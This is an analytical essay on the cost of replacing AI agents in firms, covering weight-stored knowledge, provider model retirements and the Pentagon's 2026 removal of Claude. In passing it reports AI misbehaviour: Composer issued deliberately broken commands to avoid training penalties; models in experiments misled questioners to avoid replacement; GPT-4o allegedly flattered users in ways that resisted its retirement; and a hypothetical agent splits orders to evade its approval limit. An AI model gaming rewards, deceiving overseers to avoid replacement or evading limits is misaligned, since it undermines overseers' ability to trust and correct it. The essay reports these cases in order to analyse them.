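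The clearest exception is Composer, a programming model made by the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, uses them to adjust all the model's weights, then tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. In a trial with users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%.

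Composer also learned some bad habits. When it was likely to fail at a task, it sometimes issued a deliberately broken command, because Cursor discarded those cases from training and so never penalized them. Cursor found and corrected this habit, but a firm that only read its agent's notes might never discover a similar one.

Composer's customers share the updated model, so what it learns from one firm doesn't tie that firm to Cursor. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions for individual organizations, which could create such a tie.

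Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) announced a private preview of something closer to this, a service that trains models on a customer's own data and workflows. Microsoft's human resources department reported that successful task completion rose from 13% to 87%. But the service also improves skills and the harness, so this figure doesn't show how much the new weights contributed. In *Outcome-driven learning systems* (2026), a customer support agent improved from 0.60 to 0.92 on its scoring guide with no change to its weights, and Microsoft advises customers to try that cheaper approach first.

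Microsoft AI also lists several firms that have tuned its models, including AT&T and Alaska Airlines. Woven by Toyota trained one of the models on its own record of past software fixes. This tuning puts company knowledge into the model's weights, but it is closer to occasional retraining than to learning from each day's work.

Engram goes further by training a separate model for each team. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram is still developing agents with Notion and models with Harvey, and its work with Microsoft 365 is a pilot. In the Sequoia interview, co-founder Jessy Lin said everybody was still waiting for a first proof of concept, a model that got better when people taught it like an intern.

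Other approaches are still being researched. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular "sleep" periods, in which a model moves recent knowledge into more stable weights and rehearses it on examples it generates. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". If he is right, agents that learn by updating their weights could become common, but nobody in these sources has shown that such an agent can work inside a firm for years.

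### Is knowledge in weights tacit?

The usual description of tacit knowledge comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognize a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. On this view, a buyer who senses that a foundry is in trouble may be unable to write down what she noticed, however much time she has.

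*An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) extended the idea to firms, arguing that an organization stores much of its knowledge in routines and "remembers by doing". If the pump maker stopped buying castings for five years, it would still have its manuals but would lose much of its skill at buying them. Nelson and Winter thought that the cost of putting knowledge into words usually matters more than whether anyone could do it in principle.

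Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, put much more emphasis on cost. They argued that people often call knowledge tacit when nobody has found it worthwhile to write down. Writing it down requires a shared vocabulary, or "codebook", which is expensive to develop. The expense is worthwhile if many people will use the result, but not if they can always ask an expert nearby. They also noted that experts may know their codebook so well that they never consult it, and so appear to work by instinct.

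Knowledge in weights fits neither account neatly. It is easy to copy but unreadable, whereas easily copied knowledge in human organizations is usually readable too. As Polanyi would expect, nobody can read a purchasing rule from a list of weights, and the agent itself may not be able to state the rule it follows. But anyone with access can copy the weights exactly, which nobody can do with a buyer's instincts. Weights also don't fade with disuse as a firm's routines do, although further training can overwrite them.

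The cost argument of Cowan and colleagues is more useful to the pump maker. An agent that learns by updating its weights doesn't need notes, so it may never write any. But it can answer 10,000 questions overnight, which no human expert would do. Much of what it knows would then cost the firm little to write down, at least where the firm knows what to ask. Polanyi's problem would remain for judgements that the agent can make but can't explain.

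### Moving knowledge out of the weights

| Route | What it needs | What it may lose | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole model | The weights and computers that can run them | Nothing, so bad habits move too | The owner of the weights |
| Train a successor on the incumbent's outputs | Many recorded decisions and a successor that the firm can train | Rare cases and unstated reasons | The incumbent's provider, if its terms restrict this |
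| Question the incumbent | A working incumbent that answers honestly | Anything nobody thinks to ask | The provider, if it controls access |
| Move an added weight module | The same underlying model | Nearly everything, if the model differs | The owners of the module and the model |
| Merge two models | Two models with a common origin | Skills that require conflicting changes | The owners of both models |
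| Retrain from the original work | Order records, tests and a trainable successor | Lessons from records that no longer exist | Whoever holds the records |

A copy of the weights protects the pump maker against its provider, but not against problems with the agent itself. If the agent splits orders to stay under its approval limit, the copy will too, because copying the weights carries over the agent's behavior along with its knowledge of suppliers.

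The main obstacle is access to the model's weights, since most firms only rent their model. Microsoft AI now offers some customers "MAI Licensed Weights", but the license terms determine whether a customer can keep using the weights after it leaves Microsoft. Confidential information may also make transfer harder. Microsoft restricts its tuned models to people who could already see the underlying data, so a firm that moved such a model would need similar controls at the new site.

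A firm can train a successor on the incumbent agent's outputs to imitate its decisions, without access to the incumbent's weights. AI developers call this distillation, and American developers have accused Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models.

These accusations are some evidence that a model's abilities can be transferred without its weights, since developers would have little reason to object if other models could learn hardly any skill from its outputs. The accusations don't measure how much a successor can learn this way.

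A firm's own knowledge is harder to capture this way than general ability. Almost any answer from a model shows something about how it writes or reasons, but only orders from a particular foundry show what it knows about that foundry. If a rule affects one order in 20,000 and the firm trains a successor on 10,000 past orders, there is a 61% chance that none of them involves the rule. The firm could invent test orders to fill the gap, but it would need some idea of which rule was missing.

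How the firm trains the successor also matters. Many providers show customers a model's final answer but not its reasoning. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical answers without reasoning, its accuracy fell from 31% to 24% and its responses became much shorter. Their method raised accuracy to 44% using the same answers, but it needed about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning and worked poorly on small models.

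In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, a student model also learned less and forgot more when trained on a teacher's stored answers than when trained on its own attempts. If the teacher is the old agent, the better method requires it to keep running so that it can score each of its successor's attempts. A firm that waits until the old agent is gone can use only its stored answers.

A successor agent can learn bad habits along with skills. Some of the models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, because their teacher had been given one. The pump maker would have to check that the successor agent had not also learned to split orders.

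Providers' terms of use may be another obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. The pump maker wants to buy castings, not sell AI, but it should check whether the terms allow it to train another company's model on its agent's decisions.

The firm can ask the incumbent agent what it knows about each supplier and give the answers to its successor. This works best for facts and fails where the agent can use knowledge it can't describe. An agent might also mislead its questioner to avoid replacement, as some did in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The firm can check the answers by giving the agent realistic orders to process, because its decisions may show rules it left out of its explanations.

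**Modules and merging.** Developers often leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. A common type, low-rank adaptation, changes a block of weights *W* to

*W* + *B* × *A*

where *B* and *A* are two much smaller blocks. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. *B* and *A* could hold about 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many. An adapter is therefore easy to store and send, and *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of training also reduces forgetting.

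However, an adapter is a set of corrections to one particular model's numbers. If the successor's blocks have a different shape, the adapter won't fit. Even if it fits, the successor's numbers will be different from the ones it was trained to correct. In Cowan and colleagues' terms, the original model is the codebook, and without it the adapter is meaningless. The pump maker could therefore take its adapter to another company that runs the same model, but it would probably have to train a new adapter to use a better model. Biderman says that Engram needs access to a model's weights, which is easiest to get with open models.

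Merging combines the weights of two models, often by averaging them. Suppose a weight starts at 0.5 in both models. Learning customs rules raises it to 0.8 in one model, and learning to check invoices lowers it to 0.2 in the other. The average is 0.5, so the merged model loses both changes to that weight. Merging works better when learning has changed different weights in each model, but it can't combine two unrelated models.

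Upgrades within one model family may become easier. The sleep method of Behrouz and colleagues includes a step that transfers knowledge from a smaller model to a larger one, which has room to learn more. This would help a provider move its customers to a larger version. A customer switching to a competitor would need both providers to cooperate.

The pump maker can train a successor without the incumbent's weights if it has kept records of the work the incumbent learned from. In its post on learning systems, Microsoft advises firms to turn their workflows into a practice environment with a scoring guide, so that any model can learn the job there. Microsoft sells the tools for this, but the reasoning is sound. A successor can learn from the delivery records what the incumbent learned about the foundry from late deliveries.

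### When would the knowledge be stuck?

Knowledge in an agent's weights would be impossible to transfer in practice only if every route failed. The provider would have to refuse to release the weights, or the firm would have to want a different model. The firm would also have to lack both the original records and enough of the agent's past decisions to train on, or lack permission to use them. And the current agent would have to be unavailable, unreliable or unable to explain what it knows.

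This could easily happen to a firm that rents a self-updating agent, lets the provider store its history and signs a contract with no terms for leaving. The pump maker would still have its invoices, but they don't show which quotes the agent rejected, what suppliers said in their emails or which warnings were false. If that information existed only on the provider's servers, a successor would have to learn much of the job from its own mistakes.

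With those records, the pump maker's main cost would be retraining. It would probably still lose some judgement, especially about rare events. The experiments by Shenfeld, Wang and their colleagues don't show how much, because they tested whether a model keeps what it has learned in its own weights, not whether a different model could take over the job.

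## What happens when a provider withdraws the model a firm relies on?

The replacement rule assumed the pump maker could choose when to switch. A firm that rents its model doesn't always have that choice, because providers withdraw old versions on their own schedules. The firm must then pay part of R by the provider's deadline, even if it was happy with the old model.

### How providers retire models

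Providers often sell a model under two names. A dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one fixed version. An undated name may switch to a newer version when one comes out, and Google Cloud has offered names that always point to its latest stable model. A firm that wants its agent to behave consistently should use the dated name, which works only until the provider shuts that version down.

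Withdrawal starts with deprecation, when the provider announces that it will shut down a model version and usually recommends a replacement. Requests to the old model fail after the shutdown date, according to OpenAI's retirement schedule and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Google now often redirects such requests to another model. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1, 2026. Redirection may keep an agent running, but the firm might not notice that the model has changed.

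The table gives each provider's minimum notice and some recent model lifetimes, counted from the model's release or the date in its name. Google's notice periods come from the summary in *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026).

| Provider | Minimum notice | Examples of lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialized variants, as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: 16 months; GPT-4o: 29 months |
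| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.1: 12 months; Claude Haiku 3: 25 months |
| Google | Two weeks for previews; an earliest possible closing date for stable models | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 8 weeks; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 17 months |

*AI Assurance* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months as a model's usual lifetime. But firms can't fully rely on providers' notice periods. In October 2026, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although it promises six in its policy unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. In September, Google told customers that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated", but it deprecated two of them about six weeks later.

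The withdrawal date can also depend on who sells the model. In *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), GitHub gave users of its coding assistant until July 31, four months before Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Customers can also be unsure which model names a notice covers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether a notice about the dated version of GPT-5 mini also covered the undated name. OpenAI's schedule lists both names.

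### Why a better model can break a working system

A new version of a model can score higher on average and still do worse at a particular job. Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed in 2023 that commercial GPT models behaved differently from one version to the next. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured such shifts by giving three OpenAI models the same 900 tasks, 50 times each. GPT-5.5's average score on hard mathematics was 7.3 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's. It was reliably better on 17% of the problems but reliably worse on 6%, meaning that its success rate on each of those was at least 20 points lower. Xu and Wu found both gains and losses in all nine of their comparisons.

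**Prompts.** The software company Tursio built a product on GPT-4-32k that turns plain-English questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's prompts passed all of the company's own tests with that model, but 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview and 98% with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so it could, for example, fail to sort results by date when a question asked for them "over time". Tursio restored the score to 100% by spelling out in the prompts what the old model had inferred.

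GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on instruction following when Xu and Wu graded strictly, but only 0.04 points lower when they ignored small differences in formatting. A person might not notice such differences, but a program that expects an exact format could reject the answer. Requests can also fail before the model produces anything. For example, the latest version of Anthropic's interface returns an error if a customer sets the "temperature", which controls how random the output is.

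**Tool use.** *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) found that training leaves a model with preferences suited to the harness it trained in. Moving it to a harness with more potential can therefore make it perform worse at first. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that models try to correct most of their own errors, so results often depend on whether the harness reports failures in a form the model can use. The tools themselves may also change. In September 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity Agent that renamed most of the built-in tools and changed how file editing worked. Customers who ran those tools on their own systems had 18 days to adapt before the old version closed.

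When a firm uses one AI model to grade another's work, replacing the grader can change the scores even if the work stays the same. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models judge how relevant passages were to a search. With one set of instructions, exact agreement with human graders fell from 56% for GPT-4o mini to 36% for GPT-5 mini, but with another it rose from 39% to 45%. Smaller updates introduced far fewer errors. With the first set of instructions, 28% of judgements went from right to wrong between the two GPT models, compared with 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

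### How much work is a forced migration?

Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that replaced retired models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the model had shut down, and the typical change came 39 days after the shutdown. Not all of the projects that changed late had stopped working. Of the late changes, 40% were repairs to live software, while 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure.

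Some failures were hard to notice because the software hid the error. One program that identified animal breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Longer notice seems to help. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring Claude models, and about 89% of projects replaced them late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, an interface for building agents, and only 13% of projects were late. But replacing the API meant rewriting code rather than changing a model name, which may also have encouraged people to plan ahead.

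The amount of new code depended on how much the project had built around the model:

- Projects that only sent prompts to a model typically added 6 lines.
- Agents and other projects with tools added 63.
- Projects that retrieved documents for the model added 155.
- Projects with a fine-tuned model added 693, because their tuning no longer worked with the new model.

These figures probably understate the work of a careful migration, since only 4.5% of the changes mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests. The projects were also public, and companies that keep their code private may plan better. Still, popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. The few projects that already had software for switching between models were no more punctual either, and 70% of them were late.

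A well-organized firm can end up with a more accurate system after losing its model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The old prompt worked "surprisingly well" with other models. On Verint's own test questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 13 percentage points more often than the old model, and Qwen3-32B about 10 points more often. Two open-weight models from OpenAI failed because they couldn't reliably produce the format that Verint's software needed.

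Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement and expected it to give answers at least as good at a lower cost. The test sets were small, though Casey and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to grade the answers, and Anthropic retired that model from its own service about two months after their paper appeared.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users objected. According to Nairametrics (2026), OpenAI then restored the model for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised ample notice before any future retirement. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at 100,000 people.

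OpenAI said it had brought GPT-4o back partly because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. This is an ordinary difficulty of replacing a model, and longer notice and better testing can reduce it.

Personal attachment is harder to deal with. Fortune quoted one user who wrote that other models could say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". A more capable successor with the same notes would not make up for that loss.

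Business customers had longer to prepare. They could use GPT-4o in customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's help page. Developers who built dated versions of the model into their own software have until January 14, 2027, eleven months after it left ChatGPT. Their main problem is testing and reworking that software, rather than losing a model whose style they were used to.

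A firm can still suffer both kinds of loss at once. VentureBeat reported a critic's argument that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that it shaped their behaviour "in ways that resisted its own retirement". The pump maker's remaining buyer might similarly prefer the agent she knows and find reasons to delay a switch.

### Anthropic's commitments to retired models

Anthropic retires models to free up computing capacity for new ones, but acknowledges that users lose models they value and researchers can no longer study the retired models. It also believes that retirement poses risks to safety and to the models' welfare, if they have any. The safety concern is that a model facing replacement may act to prevent it, as some did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

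In response, Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again someday. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences about future models, but does not promise to act on them. Preserving the weights makes retirement less final, which might give a model less reason to resist.

In 2026, Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it had retired on January 5. It kept the model accessible and gave it a place to publish essays, in response to the model's request for a way to share its reflections. Anthropic said in its update on Opus 3 that it can't keep every model available because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number it keeps running.

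These commitments do little for a customer whose system has stopped working, because the customer can't run the weights Anthropic keeps in storage. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but a firm that needs this urgently is in a weak position to negotiate the price.

### Does forced replacement limit entrenchment?

A firm finds out how much it depends on a model when the provider retires it, at a time the firm didn't choose. Unlike in a planned rotation, the firm can't return to the old model if the new one fails. But retirement can end an arrangement that the firm should have reconsidered earlier. Verint compared models because the one it was using was about to be retired, and it found several that were more accurate.

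Retirement also limits how long a firm can build its work around one version. Anthropic has retired every Claude model it was selling two years ago. If the pump maker's agent had started on one of them, it would now be running on at least its second model. But the firm's replacement cost could still be $2 million, because most of that cost doesn't depend on the model version.

Suppose that fitting instructions to one version's quirks adds $10,000 a month to R, and that the agent's growing stock of supplier notes adds $50,000 a month. If the version lasts 14 months, the fitted instructions can add at most $140,000. The notes pass to the next version, so after two years they have added $1.2 million, however many times the model has been replaced.

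The limit therefore largely doesn't apply to agent state kept in files. Such state can also be valuable. In *Harness^2* (2026), improved prompts, skills and scripts raised an agent's average score on a set of workplace tasks from 72.4 to 80.8 without changing the model. *Harness-Zero* (2026) proposes having a second AI agent interpret such guidance as the work proceeds, so that it remains useful after a model update. Methods like this would make forced upgrades cheaper, but they would also help a deployment keep its advantage over rivals after each upgrade.

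State stored in a rented model's weights is more exposed if the provider withdraws the model. When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions, so a customer has to repeat the tuning on a new model or do without it. Retiring a model would limit this kind of entrenchment more effectively, but the firm could also lose useful knowledge.

Retiring a model also does little to weaken a provider's hold on its customers. Only 8% of the migrations in Kim's study were to another provider, and most of the rest were to another model from the company that had retired the old one. Kim calls this a "forced upgrade funnel". Customers face a different problem when they are forced to leave a provider altogether, as the Pentagon was with Claude.

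A forced upgrade could still make the next change easier if the firm used it to build good tests and try its notes with a rival's model. Tursio built a set of 110 test questions for future migrations. Most projects seem to learn less from the experience. Kim found 85 projects that had faced at least two retirements. In those projects, 73% of the changes were late the first time, and the same share were late afterwards.

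Notes can also pass bad habits from one model to the next, much as copied weights can. If the pump maker's old model wrote that large orders go through faster in two parts, its successor might split orders because it follows the note. Testing the new model without the old notes would not reveal the problem, so the firm would also have to review the notes at each upgrade.

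## How hard was it for the Pentagon to replace Claude?

The US Defense Department spent about seven months of 2026 removing Anthropic's Claude from its systems, in the best-documented forced replacement of an AI system so far. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to stop using Claude after a dispute over terms, so the staff who relied on it had to switch even though Anthropic had not retired the model.

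### How the Pentagon came to depend on one model

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the department's classified networks. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" while its rivals made less effort to win such customers through steps like sending engineers to work alongside them. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how the department's leaders came to see this dependence as a danger. After the American raid on Venezuela in January, Anthropic asked Palantir, the contractor that hosts Claude on the secure networks, whether the military had used its model. Anthropic called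 the question routine, but Michael feared that the department could lose access to Claude in the middle of an operation. As at the pump maker, R seems to have grown for a long time before anyone senior looked at it.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth demanded terms that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Because the customer demanded the new terms, this was not hold-up by the provider.

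On August 27, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude (*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, Popular AI, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Reuters, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear that case, and in late November Morse thought the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

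### From the order to the exit

On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days (by September 2).

The Pentagon couldn't drop Claude immediately because it was using it in the war with Iran, where AI helped identify potential targets. On March 17, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to a replacement, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In early June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

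On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (Ferreira, 2026) cites an October 5 BBC report that the department had completely stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. It puts the delay at about two months, but the dates support only about one month.

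Michael's 90% figure is hard to interpret because he didn't say what he was counting. If he meant 90% of systems, the remaining 10% could have included the ones that depended most on Claude. He had also led the department's negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to present the exit as a success.

He also said that all the work on Maven, Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence and targeting weapons, had moved "months ago". That is plausible for some of its users. As early as March 20, a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. But if Maven was among the classified systems where replacements were still being tested in June, the move finished at most three months before Michael spoke.

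### What the Pentagon had to replace

The model itself was easy to replace. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", and the magazine put the time needed at minutes. Replacing everything that people had built or learned around Claude took longer.

Any successor had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, called software changes at the department "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. The pump maker also has to decide how far to trust a new agent, but it doesn't have to wait for a government review.

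Replacing Claude in Maven required more than approval, because Palantir had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. One source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). Some of the work of replacing Claude was therefore inside a contractor's product, where the Pentagon may have had trouble seeing it. Indeed, the department had to order its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic.

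Developers had also built their own agents to sift through very large amounts of data, and they expected to lose these agents in the move, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. They were losing Claude Code too, which was widely used for writing software. It is unclear whether they later rebuilt the agents on another model or gave them up.

Finally, users had to replace what they had learned about Claude over months of trial and error, such as which prompts worked badly and which answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. If so, their experience with Claude would do some harm at first by giving them confidence in the wrong checks. The heaviest users had the most to relearn because they had built the most customized workflows.

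### Manual work and delay

Early in the phase-out, staff took over some of Claude's work. One official told Reuters that for some queries of large datasets, staff had gone from using Claude to working by hand in tools such as Microsoft Excel. The official called the change wasteful but said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

Nobody has published a measurement of the lost output. In September, an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That is one person's impression, and it is mainly a complaint about GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. The official could not connect other software to it, build agents on it or use it inside an email inbox. Those limits would slow down work with any model. They may not have applied to everyone, since in July the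 department was training some sailors to build agents.

A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to create automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors were weighing whether to switch suppliers quickly or to remove Claude in a way that would let them return to it.

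Waiting made some sense under the replacement rule, because a settlement in June would have made an agency pay for two moves instead of one. But staff who kept building workflows on Claude while they waited increased R. Air Force Times quotes only a handful of mostly anonymous people, so it doesn't show how common this was.

### Forecasts and the outcome

The most pessimistic public forecast came from Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, who had helped the military adopt AI chatbots. He said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

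| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | Saunders, early in the phase-out | The whole exit took about 7 months |
| "Months" to recertify systems that used Claude | An unnamed contractor, at about the same time | Consistent with the outcome |
| Removal within 180 days | The chief information officer, March 6 | About a month late |
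| The last 10% by the end of September | Michael, September 10 | Complete by October 5 at the latest |

Several things may explain why the exit was faster than Saunders expected. He was describing replacing one system with another, but the Pentagon kept Maven and the classified networks and had to change only the model and the parts fitted to it. Other suppliers were eager for the work. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported that the government was starting to use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud. The department's leaders badly wanted the change and could order staff and contractors to make it. Few companies have that much authority over their suppliers, or several rival suppliers ready to take over immediately.

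The forecast and the outcome also measure different things. Saunders estimated how long it would take to get a successor approved, but the Pentagon could stop using Claude sooner by doing some tasks by hand and dropping others. The department took seven months to stop using Claude, and it may have taken longer to restore everything Claude had been doing.

The total cost is not public. Saunders called it "substantial" without giving a figure. Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, but that is for the whole platform and related work, not the price of changing the model. Anthropic has said that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but that is a loss to the supplier and can't be used to estimate R.

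### Was Claude entrenched?

Claude was hard enough to replace that the Pentagon was slow to stop using it, though it did eventually stop. Hegseth had declared Claude a risk to national security, yet the department kept using it for months, including in a war, because stopping immediately would have been worse.

Some of the reluctance to leave Claude may have come from its quality rather than from entrenchment. Several people Reuters spoke to thought Claude was better, and one contractor said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. If he was right, users may have preferred Claude earlier partly because they were used to it, or the rival models may have improved by then. A fair comparison would give each model workflows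 designed for it and give users time to learn its faults, but no such comparison is public.

It is also uncertain how much better the new terms were for the Pentagon. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the demand for unrestricted use, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash. The Pentagon more clearly gained a choice of suppliers. Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

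Anthropic does not seem to have obstructed the handover. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon in case they failed to agree. He said he did not want to deprive troops of important tools during major combat operations. A provider that refused to cooperate could have made the exit much harder.

No source suggests that Claude itself resisted, but it had little opportunity to. Kahn said the department used it more like a chatbot than an agent working on its own. It summarized information in certain places on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. The agents that developers had built were an exception, and were among the things staff most minded losing.

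The pump maker's agent does far more by itself than Claude did at the Pentagon, so a replacement would have more to take over. The firm would also find it harder to fall back on manual work, because it has only one buyer left on staff, while the Pentagon still had people who could do the job slowly in Excel.

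## Can entrenchment arise without intent?

Claude became hard for the Pentagon to replace, but no source suggests that it tried to make itself so. Shleifer and Vishny describe people who do this on purpose, such as a secretary whose filing system nobody else can follow. But a secretary who simply filed everything in the way that was quickest for her might end up with an equally baffling system. An AI agent could similarly raise R by accident. Replacing it would cost the firm as much as if the agent had acted deliberately, but the firm would need a different remedy.

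### Tools that suit the agent

An agent told to do its job well will keep using whatever works for it. Suppose the pump maker's agent finds two ways to convert a supplier's price list. It can write a long script with a rule for every column, or a short one that extracts the raw text and leaves the agent to interpret it. If the agent is unusually good at reading messy text, the short script causes fewer errors, so the agent writes the next fifty-nine the same way. The firm then owns sixty scripts that work well only with a model that shares this strength, although the agent considered only error rates.

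Agents can also build a lot because building takes them little effort. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) examines software that employees use without their IT department's approval. Employees used to get such software from someone else, but now they can have an agent build it. The agent leaves behind scripts, automations and integrations, some of which call a model and can create more without a person involved.

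Much of what an agent builds may be clutter. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared several AI systems that wrote software for evaluating agents. The more autonomous ones wrote more code, including more files that nothing ever ran, but their evaluations were no better. An agent's successor still has to find out which of these files it can ignore.

### Documentation that nobody rewards

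Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) explains why people neglect work that nobody measures. If an employee has two tasks and the employer can measure only one, stronger rewards for that task draw effort away from the other. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

Suppose an hour of chasing discounts saves the pump maker $100 this quarter, while an hour of explaining old notes would lower R by $300. If there is an even chance that the firm will switch agents, the explanation is worth $150 and is the better use of the hour. But that value doesn't appear in the quarterly results, so an agent judged on those results will chase discounts.

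An AI agent also has limited time and computing power, and its training and instructions favour some results over others. It has good reason to write notes that help it later, because they improve its measured results, but nothing rewards it for making those notes clear to a different agent. The pump maker could therefore end up with thousands of unexplained notes like "Do not buy castings from Harrow".

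*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* calls for evaluations that go beyond immediate task completion, because tests of completion alone will miss the problem.

### Staff who adapt and lose practice

A firm's employees also adapt to the agent. The political theorist Langdon Winner called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". Because its agent works by email, the pump maker might drop a good foundry that takes orders only by telephone. After a few years, the firm's suppliers would suit this agent better than an agent that could make calls.

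Hila (2026) uses game theory in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* to argue that sensible individual decisions to delegate can produce a bad result for everyone. Each person saves time by relying on AI, but shared standards of checking decline when most people do so. The argument is theoretical and concerns society at large, but something similar could happen in one office. Each buyer who lets the agent negotiate saves an hour, and no buyer has a personal reason to keep up their own negotiating skills.

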